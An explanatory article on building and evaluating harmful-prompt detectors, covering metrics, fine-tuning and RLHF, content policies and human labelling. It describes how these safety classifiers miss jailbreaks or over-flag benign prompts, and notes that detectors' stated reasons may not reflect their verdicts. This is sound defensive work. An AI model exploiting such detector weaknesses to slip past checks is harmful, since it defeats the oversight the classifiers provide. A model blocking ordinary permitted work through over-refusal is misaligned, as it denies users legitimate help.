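# Training a harmful-prompt detector with human feedback and curated datasets

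## What a harmful-prompt detector is and what aligning one means

A harmful-prompt detector is a model that checks what a user sends to an AI system for harmful requests. A separate main model answers the user, and the detector's output helps determine whether the request reaches that model. Developers also call detectors guard models, guardrails or safety classifiers. They use detectors in addition to training the main model to refuse harmful requests, so that if one safeguard misses a request, the other may still stop it.

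### Where the detector sits and what it returns

A developer can place a detector in front of the main model to check prompts, behind it to check responses before the user receives them, or in both positions. According to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main model, but the check adds delay and expense to every request, including the harmless ones. A service can also run detectors in sequence. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages that touch on biology or self-harm, and a slower model then reviews only those, according to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

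*Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives a current example of what happens after a detector fires. The developer's program receives a refusal, which usually includes a category, such as cyber or biological harm, and a short explanation. The program can then send the same request to another Claude model, which will often answer it. The detector can also stop an answer partway through, and the developer should then discard the partial text. Anthropic warns that legitimate security work and life-science research can also trigger refusals.

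The simplest output of a detector is a label, safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, produces one of those two words on its first line and, if the word is "unsafe", lists the violated categories on the second. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, also use the probability that the model assigns to that first word as a score. OpenAI's moderation service, described in *Moderation*, returns an overall flag, a yes or no for each of thirteen categories, and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. With scores, a developer can choose the threshold above which a prompt is flagged and send borderline cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic blocking decisions.

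Some newer detectors also write out a reason for the verdict. A reviewer can check that reason against the rules, which is not possible with a number alone. It is less clear whether the stated reason actually produced the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) points out that developers of reasoning detectors generally have not tested this.

Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks, even when one model does both. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks a safe question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe response that recommends stealing one from a zoo. Their dataset suggests that such pairs are fairly common, at least among prompts collected for safety work. Of its 13,997 pairs, 6,769 have an unsafe prompt and 7,447 have an unsafe response, so at least 678 must combine a safe prompt with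 an unsafe response. A harmful prompt can also have a safe response, as when the main model declines to help. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) therefore have their detector judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Because the prompt and response labels can differ, people assembling training data can't use a response's label as the label for its prompt.

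### Counting the errors

A detector can miss a harmful prompt or flag a harmless one, and the usual measures weigh these two errors differently. Suppose 340 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. This proportion is realistic, because *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports undesired content in 3.4% of a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. The detector's results below are invented for illustration.

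| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 306 | 34 | 340 |
| Harmless prompts | 483 | 9,177 | 9,660 |
| Total | 789 | 9,211 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags (here 306 of 340, or 90%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless prompts that it flags (483 of 9,660, or 5%). Some authors instead report specificity, the share of harmless prompts that pass (95%). *Precision* is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful (306 of 789, or about 39%). *F1*, about 54% here, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays closer to the lower of the two.

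Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 28 to 1, so a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags more harmless prompts than harmful ones, and six in ten of its flags are wrong. Accuracy would hide this problem, because the detector still classifies 94.8% of prompts correctly. A detector that flagged nothing would classify 96.6% correctly.

Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test set. On a set with 5,000 of each, the same detector would flag 4,500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 92%. This matters when reading published scores because test sets differ widely in their mix. For example, Artificial Analysis used both ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a public chatbot that is about 7% toxic, and XSTest, a hand-written set in which 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe.

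Recall alone can be very misleading. In *Refining Input Guardrails*, Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's PromptGuard on a mixture of safe prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. PromptGuard had the highest recall of the three detectors compared, at 98.2%, but its false positive rate was 99.8%, so it flagged nearly every prompt, safe or not. Its F1 of 63.8% only weakly indicated this problem.

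False positives also affect billing. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request before any output, Anthropic charges for it only if it falls in a category where the company measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these categories include biology but not cybersecurity.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in plain words

Most of the detectors discussed here start as general language models. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer shows the model many inputs, each with the answer it should give. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the given answers more probable. For a detector, the input is a prompt and the answer is its label, perhaps with a category or a written reason. To build Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues set aside a quarter of their labelled pairs for testing and trained a 7-billion-parameter model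 on the rest, roughly 10,500 pairs, for about one pass.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) takes more steps. First, people read several answers to the same input and say which they prefer. Next, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences and score any answer. Finally, the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Using the reward model instead of people at this last stage makes the method affordable, but any error in the reward model affects the training.

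*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before training the reward model. People usually count this round as the first of the "three steps" of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, puts the scale in that period at about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, then about 100,000 prompts for the reward model and about another 100,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers now use more stages and more kinds of training.

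RLHF developed around chat assistants, where a question has many acceptable answers and people find it easier to compare two of them than to write the ideal one. A detector's task is narrower. If its answer is a single word, a person can supply the right one, and comparing "safe" with "unsafe" gives no more information than the label. Comparisons are more useful when harm is a matter of degree and people can rank two prompts more reliably than they can score either one. They can also help when the detector writes reasons, since two outputs may give the same correct verdict but one may explain it better.

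### From labels to written reasons

The moderation classifier that Markov and colleagues described in 2022 was a small GPT model with eight outputs, one for each category of undesired content. It learned only from labels that human annotators assigned using written instructions, and its input did not include those instructions. Llama Guard, from December 2023, included the list of categories in the model's input, alongside the conversation. During training, Inan and colleagues removed categories at random and changed an example's label to "safe" whenever they had removed the category it violated, so that the model would learn to apply only the categories in its input. Later detectors also wrote out their reasoning. GuardReasoner, from January 2025, learned from about 127,000 examples with 460,000 reasoning steps. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes any content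 policy (the written rules that define which prompts count as harmful) together with the text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning.

The later designs have not made the earlier ones obsolete. Across six sets of test prompts, Liu and colleagues report an average F1 of 81.1% for their largest model, compared with 68.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 78.0% for WildGuard, which gives verdicts without reasoning. But their training data included the training portions of three of the six sets, which probably helped. On OpenAI's moderation set, which they did not train on, their model scored 72.0%, while the original Llama Guard scored 75.8%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* finds no consistent advantage for reasoning detectors as of July 2026.

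### What the people supplied

Much of what this field calls human feedback is plain labels or a model's verdict. For Llama Guard, for example, Inan and colleagues started with a dataset of human preferences about harmlessness, the kind of data used in RLHF. They kept only the first prompt of each conversation and discarded everything else, so the detector was not trained on the preferences. Meta's in-house red team, the staff who probe its models for weaknesses, then labelled those prompts and new responses from a Llama model.

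GuardReasoner trains on preferred and rejected answers, using a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reward model. No person compared the answers. The detector first learned to imitate reasons that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct labels. The partly trained detector then answered each prompt several times. An answer could serve as the preferred one if its verdict matched the existing label, and as the rejected one if it contradicted the label. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also generated accepted and rejected explanations by machine, but then annotated them by hand, for a training set of 400 queries.

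People were more directly involved in training Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based. OpenAI rewarded it for matching the verdicts of human experts, and does not mention comparisons or a reward model. *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, lists one detector that did go through the full sequence, Beaver-Guard-V, whose developers trained a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning.

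Methods differ in what people contribute. People may label prompts, rank answers, correct explanations, or only write the rules that a model annotator (a language model that assigns labels in place of a person) applies. In that last case, the detector learns to reproduce the model annotator's labels, including the mistaken ones.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

A detector is aligned when it classifies prompts as intended. This can mean either that its classifications follow from a written content policy or that they match the judgements of certain people, such as a company's safety experts or the users of a service.

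In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction for the people who label data. Under the prescriptive approach, annotators apply the guidelines and set their own opinions aside. Under the descriptive approach, they give their opinions. In an experiment, three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Average agreement was 93.7% in the group with detailed guidelines, 73.9% in the group that answered from personal feeling, and 72.5% in the group that received only a short definition of hate speech. The experiment was small and concerned hate speech, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other kinds of harm. It does suggest that "agreement with people" is a vague target until someone specifies which people, and that a brief definition does little to replace annotators'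 own views.

The two senses often lead to the same verdict, but they differ on a prompt such as "Tighten this sentence from my war novel: the shell took his leg, and he died before the medic came." The sentence fits the violence category of OpenAI's moderation service, which covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", but few people would call the request harmful. A detector that flags it matches the written definition but not most people's judgment. Markov and colleagues noted that "I will kill you" counts as violence under their categories, although it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

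The target the developer chose determines whether the flag is a mistake by the detector or a flaw in the rule. A developer who dislikes the result can rewrite the rule. The content policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its test of gpt-oss-safeguard exempts fiction that does not seek to enable harm, so the novelist's prompt is safe under that policy.

A developer may also deliberately depart from the human judgement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a safety margin around the company's biology classifier, where it blocks requests that are very likely benign. Most of those blocks count as false positives if the labels record what people consider harmful, but they are correct if the labels record where Anthropic meant to draw the line.

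## Writing the rules the labels will follow

A content policy often starts as a list of things a company does not want its AI system to help with. To label prompts consistently, people also need a definition of each category, its exceptions, examples of prompts that do and don't belong in it, and the set of verdicts they can choose from.

### From a content policy to labels

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025) published the content policy for its detector in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The policy has nine categories for prompts, each with a short definition. The violence category covers instructions for violent acts and for making or acquiring weapons, as well as depictions of violence. Threats come under "Unethical Acts", along with insults and harassment.

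Definitions this short don't settle how to label some prompts. For example, a programmer might ask, "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program. A novelist might ask for the threatening letter that a stalker sends to the heroine, and a third user might ask which household chemicals must not be mixed. Qwen's definitions, read literally, would cover the novelist's request because they list threats and don't mention fiction. The chemicals question is harder to classify. The user isn't asking for help with a violent or illegal act, but the team also wants to flag prompts that "raise potentially harmful topics".

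The table shows how three invented rules would label these prompts.

| Rule: flag a prompt if... | Python process | Novelist's letter | Household chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| it mentions killing, threats or dangerous substances | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| someone could use the answer to hurt or frighten another person | Safe | Harmful | Harmful |
| someone could use the answer that way, unless the prompt asks for fiction or safety information | Safe | Safe | Safe |

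A detector can behave as though it had learned something like the first rule, even though no developer would choose it. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* mentions a medical physicist who called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because his work often involves the word "nuclear". One user's complaint isn't enough to establish how common such errors are, or whether they come from the written rules or the training data.

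The exceptions in the third rule also need limits, since anyone can add "for my novel" to a request. The content policy could exempt fiction unless the text would work as a real threat, for instance because it names the user's neighbour and her street. It could exempt safety information unless the user asks how to produce more of a toxic gas or expose someone to it. Pairs of examples make these limits easier to apply and can keep annotators from reading the same exception differently. For example, "Which household chemicals must not be mixed?" would be safe, and "Which of them would fill a closed room with gas fastest?" would be harmful.

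Whether the chemicals question should count as harmful also depends on what the developer expects the main model to do with it. A good answer would be a safety warning. The Qwen Team found that labels in public test sets differ more for prompts than for responses. The team suggests, but did not test, that some test-set makers let borderline prompts through because they trust the main model to answer safely ("trust-but-verify"), while others stop a risky prompt even if the answer might have been harmless ("prevent-at-source"). A content policy should state which approach it takes, because annotators who have to guess will label the chemicals question both ways.

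### Drawing the categories

Categories matter even when the detector outputs only safe or unsafe, because annotators use them to decide what counts as unsafe. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a detector from the French company Mistral, describes four principles used to design categories for a test. Neighbouring categories should not overlap, and they should differ in type of harm, not severity. Their names should describe concrete actions rather than use abstract legal terms. Every category should also have at least one close neighbour, so that the test can check whether a detector tells the two apart.

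The first principle is difficult to follow with real conversations. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined samples from nine safety datasets under 15 categories, after merging categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination. Even so, 35% of the unsafe examples belonged to more than one category. A threatening letter, for example, may be both harassment and a threat of violence. Annotators therefore need either the option to choose several categories or a rule about which one takes priority.

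Two sensible schemes can divide the same subject in ways that don't match. Calvi and colleagues used one scheme for training and another for testing. The training scheme has 15 categories for hate and harassment, and the test scheme has four. The training scheme groups sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test scheme groups it by consent. Translating a label from one scheme into the other often requires going back to the text. Mo and colleagues relabelled their whole collection for this reason.

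### Two labels, a scale or a middle class

Using only two labels, "safe" and "harmful", makes annotators decide on every prompt and gives the developer a clear training target, but it doesn't record whether a case was easy or borderline. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that a binary boundary is especially unsuitable for dual-use subjects such as biology, where a general answer may be safe but can sometimes still help someone do harm. The paper is about when a main model should refuse. The problem can be worse for a detector that blocks prompts, because it has to decide before the main model can give a general answer.

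A severity scale records how bad the harm would be. On a scale from 0 to 3, an annotator might give the Python prompt 0, the chemicals question 1, and the question about filling a room with gas 3. An operator could then block only 2 and 3 on one service and everything above 0 on another. The scale makes the content policy more work to write, because it needs a definition for each level and examples at three boundaries instead of one. Assigning one severity to each category takes less work, but it gives a mild threat the same severity as a serious one. Calvi and colleagues do this with their 73 training categories, which they sort into four tiers from critical (19 categories) to low (8).

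If the training labels were only "safe" and "harmful", a detector's score reflects how strongly the model predicts "harmful", not how severe the harm would be. An obvious insult might score 0.99 and an ambiguous question about a pathogen 0.60, although the pathogen could do far more damage.

A label between safe and unsafe lets annotators mark prompts that two reasonable content policies would label differently. The Qwen Team calls this label "controversial" and uses it for content whose harmfulness depends on context, or that people and applications might judge differently. The team describes safe, controversial and unsafe as severity levels, but it defines "controversial" by disagreement. A question about a dangerous virus could be controversial because the possible harm is grave and the user is probably a student.

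### How Qwen3Guard builds its "controversial" class

Few of the team's original examples, human-labelled or synthetic, were controversial, so the team used trained detectors to find more. It had noticed that the mix of training examples affects how strict a detector is. When the team doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples from an even split, the detector accepted some borderline prompts it had previously flagged.

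The team split its training data, more than 1.19 million examples in all, into two halves. On the first half it trained two detectors, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one became permissive and the other strict. Both then labelled the second half, and where they disagreed the team assigned the label "controversial". It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Afterwards it used a larger Qwen model to correct remaining errors. (The Qwen Team describes the detector trained on extra safe examples as the strict one, which contradicts its own earlier finding. The two descriptions were probably switched, and the method works either way, since it needs only one detector of each kind.)

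This procedure doesn't quite match the written definition, which is about disagreement between applications. It finds prompts close to the boundary that Qwen's own models learned. If both detectors confidently flag the novelist's letter, the procedure labels it "unsafe", however much people would argue about it. The Python prompt gets the label "controversial" if the word "kill" causes one detector to misclassify it, even though no person would dispute that prompt.

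When the detector runs, the operator decides whether controversial prompts count as unsafe or safe. The team tested both settings on its 4-billion-parameter model and compared them with a version trained on only two labels. The figures are F1 scores on prompts, in percent, and the last row is the average over all seven test sets.

| Test set | Two labels only | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
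|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Average of seven sets | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The better setting depends on the test set. Treating controversial prompts as safe raises the score by 12 to 15 points on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, whose makers labelled more permissively, but lowers it by almost 16 on the stricter Aegis set. On average, neither setting beats the version with two labels. The controversial label improves the average only when someone picks the better setting for each test set, which raises it to 89.4%.

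The team reports, as its main result, an average F1 of 90.0% on English prompts for its largest model, using the better setting each time. With one setting throughout, the average is about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an earlier detector. An operator can reasonably choose a setting to suit its own content policy, but needs some prompts labelled under that policy to know which setting fits.

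### Fixed categories

Most detectors learn one set of categories during training. A classifier that learns only from labels can be fast, cheap and accurate, but OpenAI points out that changing its rules requires retraining it.

A detector can also do badly when someone else's rules apply. The Qwen Team tested several detectors on its own set of politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. WildGuard, a detector with fixed categories, had an F1 of 17.8% on that set but 82.0% on a Chinese translation of its developers' own test set, so language can't explain most of the gap. WildGuard probably never learned to treat such prompts as harmful, and many developers would not want it to. Qwen3Guard's largest model scored 88.6% if controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 72.3% if they counted as safe, so even under Qwen's own rules many of these prompts fall in the controversial class, between safe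 and unsafe.

Rules taken from legislation cause similar trouble. On a test based on the EU AI Act, *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports an average F1 of 13% for the original Llama Guard, 48% for Llama Guard 2 and 28% for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail.

Mo and colleagues tested detection and categorisation separately. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard achieved an F1 of 80.2% at finding unsafe conversations in their collection, but only 37.5% at assigning the right categories from their new scheme. Fine-tuning on that scheme raised the scores to 91.3% and 71.8%. However, on conversations from two sources left out of the training data, the fine-tuned detector scored only 36.9% and 23.1%. It had apparently learned to apply the new categories only to the kinds of text it had seen in training.

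Mo and colleagues try to make changes easier by using several small detectors, each covering one area of harm, and a router that selects which ones to run on a conversation. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer trains one more small detector and updates the router. The developer still needs labelled examples of the new harm.

### Rules supplied when the detector runs

The alternative is to give the detector the rules together with each prompt. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories can be correct, since the same content may be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform. OpenAI's example is a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating, which a general safety dataset is unlikely to cover.

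To make a detector follow the rules in its input, training has to include cases in which the right answer depends on those rules. If the rules are the same in every training example, the model can reach the right answers without using them. Qwen3Guard's input contains its category definitions, yet Calvi and colleagues class it as a detector whose rules operators aren't meant to change.

OpenAI says it taught its internal tool, Safety Reasoner, to reason from the content policy to a verdict by rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts. To test gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI gave the model several content policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model answered correctly 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. The general models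 they were built from scored about 32%, so the extra training helped.

The scoring method makes these figures look worse than they are. If each text came with five content policies, and a model had an independent 86% chance of getting each verdict right, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of content policies it used, so its figures can't be converted into an accuracy for each verdict.

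Mistral released Shieldstral, a much smaller detector with 3 billion parameters, in August 2026. It answers one yes-or-no question about a text and gives no reasons. Its input consists of an instruction that sets the context and how strict to be, the question, and the text. The operator calculates a score as exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)), where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw values for the two answers. For example, values of 1.2 and 0.4 would give a score of 0.69, which is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the detector would flag the text.

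*Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the guide Mistral published with the model, recommends one rule per question. The question should also be a full sentence, such as "Does this text describe deliberate physical harm?", not a keyword or label. The choice of verb matters. The novelist's request doesn't *promote* violence, but it may well *contain* a threat, so an operator who wants to allow fiction should avoid asking whether the text contains one.

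### How Shieldstral learned from near misses

Calvi and colleagues trained Shieldstral on about 54.1 million examples. About 45.2 million came from public text datasets, which the team converted into its format of instruction, question and text. Another 4.5 million included images, and the team generated the remaining 4.4 million from its categories with the help of a language model.

The conversion produced several examples from each harmful text. If a public dataset marked a message as promoting violence towards children, the team could ask whether it was unsafe, whether it promoted violence, and whether it promoted violence towards children, all with the answer "yes". It could also pair the message with a question about a category that didn't apply, such as sexual content, with the answer "no". A model that answered "yes" to anything unpleasant would get that last example wrong.

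Models learn mostly broad distinctions from public datasets, so the team generated examples using categories that are easy to confuse. They gave a language model a safe text, a target category and a neighbouring category. The language model rewrote the text to violate the target category but not the neighbouring one, and wrote a question about each. Shieldstral had to learn to answer "yes" to the question about the target category and "no" to the one about the neighbouring category, even though the text was harmful.

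The team measured the effect on a validation set whose categories it had designed separately. Before any safety training, the base model answered "no" every time, for an F1 of zero. Training on public data raised this to 61.1%, and adding the generated examples raised it to 84.4%. The base model's "no" answers were right on 37.8% of the examples, so the correct answer must have been "yes" for about 62% of them. A detector that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 77%. The version trained on public data scored below that because it missed more than half of the violations, though its "yes" answers were usually right. The version also trained on generated examples scored above it, with a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 75.9%.

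The generated examples slightly reduced F1 on an ordinary test, Aegis 2.0, from 88.5% to 87.1%. Mistral recovered most of this loss by merging three versions of the model into one, which also raised F1 on the validation set to 88.7%.

### The test on unfamiliar rules

For the final comparison, Calvi and colleagues used 52 detailed categories in 12 broad groups, and wrote one fixed question for each category and group. The test texts came in pairs, with one text that matched the question and another that was harmful in a related way. For a question about deliberate physical harm, for example, the second text described a kidnapping, and the correct answer was "no". A detector that ignored the question and flagged everything harmful would get the second text in each pair wrong.

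OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the highest F1, at 94.1%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Safety scored 91.8%, according to The Decoder, and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. The two leading models generated reasoning before answering, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is almost seven times the size of Shieldstral. Shieldstral is less than three points behind the top score, which is a small gap given how much less computation it needs.

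Mistral built this test using the same general method of near-miss pairs that it used for training. It took precautions, such as using different language models to write the test texts, and none of the 52 categories matches a training category exactly. Still, ten of the twelve broad groups have a rough counterpart in the training data, so the test differs from that data more in wording and boundaries than in subject. Each published question is also a single sentence with no exceptions written into it. A high score therefore doesn't show that a detector could apply a page of rules that allows threatening letters in novels unless they name a real person.

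Each model's scores also vary widely between rules. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 90.1% on hate speech and 94.5% on discrimination, but only 65.0% on "group attacks", the broader category containing both. Shieldstral scored 93.9% on group attacks but 72.6% on "mass violence". An operator can't tell from a model's average score how well it will apply a particular rule.

### Does the supplied rule control the verdict?

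The main argument for supplied rules is that operators can correct them quickly. Rules do change after release, as when Anthropic rewrote its biology rules for Claude Fable 5. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can update a content policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A developer who decides that the chemicals question should pass can add a sentence to the rules and test the result the same day. Supplied rules also help operators who have too few labelled examples to train their own detector.

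But the model's training affects how it interprets the new sentence. To train Shieldstral's strictness setting, for example, Calvi and colleagues attached "strict" instructions to datasets of jailbreaks, "moderate" ones to general safety data, and "lenient" ones to data about response quality. The model therefore learned what "strict" means from the labels in those datasets. An operator who writes "apply a strict standard" gets something close to those annotators' standard, which may differ from the operator's own. The team also removed public examples when another language model disagreed with their labels. This removes mistakes, but probably also some of the disputed cases for which an operator most needs the rule.

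Written reasons don't fully solve this, even though an operator can check them against the rule. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the content policy the model was given. Reasoning also takes a lot of computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

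These problems may be minor for a broad rule in a familiar area, but they are more serious when the rule has unusual exceptions or the prompts differ from the training data. Shieldstral's F1 on prompts was 91.4% in English but 55.5% in Indonesian, and rewriting the question is unlikely to close a gap that large. In these cases, the developer still needs labelled examples to test whether the model applies the rule correctly and to train it if it doesn't.

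## Labelling the prompts and handling disagreement

Developers turn a content policy into training data by labelling individual prompts according to it. Those who use human labellers usually train and test them first, collect more than one label for at least some prompts, resolve conflicts, and check samples of the finished labels. Even careful labelling leaves some disagreement, and how developers resolve it can determine whether the detector blocks a prompt.

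### From trained annotators to a final label

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a family of IBM detectors, gives "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of a harmful prompt. An annotator could reasonably label it safe, because the person asking may be locked out of their own phone or trying to get into someone else's.

Padhi and colleagues had three people label each item independently, because a single label would hide uncertainty about the item. The first round covered 7,000 pairs of a prompt and a response. The annotators marked the prompt and the response separately as safe or unsafe, and chose from eight categories: six kinds of harm, a refusal by the AI system, and "other". The guidelines define each category in a sentence and give one example. They also count a prompt as unsafe if it is unsafe "by common-sense" and an AI model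 should not answer it. This clause covers harms that the list omits, but it makes the labels depend more on the annotators' own views. The paper lists 18 annotators, all in the United States, including eight in Florida.

Three human labels for every item are expensive, so some developers use people only where models disagree. Mo and colleagues did this when they relabelled GuardZoo, their collection of 32,460 conversations. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) first labelled every conversation. The team accepted the label if all three models gave the same verdict and the same categories. This settled 20,133 conversations, and trained annotators decided the other 12,327 using category definitions and standard examples.

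The annotators came from a data-labelling company, which supplied a stable core of 20 to 30 people. Before starting, they studied the categories, completed trial annotations and passed an exam. The researchers reviewed a pilot batch of 200 conversations themselves and sent work with many errors back for revision. Once the work was running steadily, they inspected a random sample of new labels every day to catch any gradual change in how the annotators applied the rules.

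Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, although people decided only 38% of its labels. Annotators never saw the conversations on which all three models agreed, so they could not correct mistakes the models shared. A developer who uses this method can estimate how often the models share a mistake by having people label a random sample of the unanimous cases.

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller process for labelling AIMS, a dataset of difficult prompts. Six university students first labelled the same 30 prompts, which brought out ambiguous cases before the team finished the guidelines. In the main round, the students couldn't see a prompt's existing label or each other's answers. They wrote one sentence about what the user wanted, then rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When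 labels conflict, these sentences can show whether two people disagreed about the user's aim or about whether that aim was harmful.

The students could also set a prompt aside if it was nonsensical, too ambiguous, or something they preferred not to label. The team dropped 222 of the 1,946 annotations (11.4%), mainly because students had set the prompts aside. The remaining labels are probably more reliable, but the dataset has lost some of the ambiguous prompts that a detector will have to classify in use.

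### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two annotators will agree on some prompts by luck, especially if most prompts are harmless and both annotators rarely flag anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts on which the annotators agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each flagged as many prompts as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows the calculation for two invented cases, each with 100 prompts.

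| | Each annotator flags 50 | Each annotator flags 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the prompt | 40 | 5 |
| Neither flags it | 40 | 85 |
| Only one flags it | 20 | 10 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60 | 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44 |

The annotators who flag ten prompts each agree more often, but their kappa is lower. They share only five flagged prompts, and most of their agreement comes from prompts that almost anyone would leave unflagged. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts each person flagged.

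The case with 80% agreement is close to a real result from Ferrao and colleagues, who asked two people to accept or reject 100 machine-written descriptions of what users wanted. The two agreed on 80% of the descriptions, for a kappa of 0.597. For the harm labels in AIMS, kappa was 0.55, based on 225 prompts that more than one person labelled. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the four-point scale, but a disagreement between the two middle points is a disagreement about whether the prompt is safe or harmful.

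Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. Padhi and colleagues report agreement scores between 0.82 and 0.89 for most categories of prompt, but only 0.725 for jailbreaking, probably because people who write jailbreaks try to disguise them.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. If all the annotators learned the same misreading of a rule in training, they would agree on the wrong labels. Comparing some of their labels with those of an expert on the content policy can reveal this.

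### What relabelling finds

Ferrao and colleagues took their prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training and testing detectors. After they merged the four-point scale into safe and harmful, the new labels matched the original ones on 72.5% of prompts. The students changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts.

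The 27.5% figure comes from a sample of difficult prompts, so it does not measure how much of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The team selected these prompts with three small classifiers, keeping only those with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Old and new labels would probably match much more often on a random sample, which would include many obvious cases.

A mismatch also doesn't show which label is wrong. If two annotators flag prompts equally often, a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on at least 77.5% of the prompts. The students may have agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the old labels. A small gain in detector performance is some evidence that the new labels are better. A detector trained on them had an average F1 of 0.811, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the same prompts with their old labels.

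In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used a model to check the labels for the Protect detector, which their company, FutureAGI, developed. They had combined many public datasets with private company data, and when they inspected the labels by hand, many seemed to depend on keywords and ignore the context. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro read each item, explain its judgement and propose a label. Its proposed labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 text labels. Of the proposed changes, 9,738 were from "failed" (a violation) to "passed", and only 341 were from "passed" to "failed".

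This figure counts the changes that the model proposed, and the researchers checked only samples of them, so it isn't an error rate either. If Gemini was too lenient, it would have produced the same pattern as a dataset full of false alarms. The result also doesn't carry over to safety datasets in general, because the sources were a particular selection with many keyword-based labels. The team was more cautious with images, keeping every label that marked an image as a violation even when the model disagreed.

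The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. In AIMS, people moved slightly more prompts to harmful than to safe, while 97% of the changes Gemini proposed to Protect's text labels were towards safe. A detector trained on Gemini's labels should flag less, which is an improvement only if Gemini was right.
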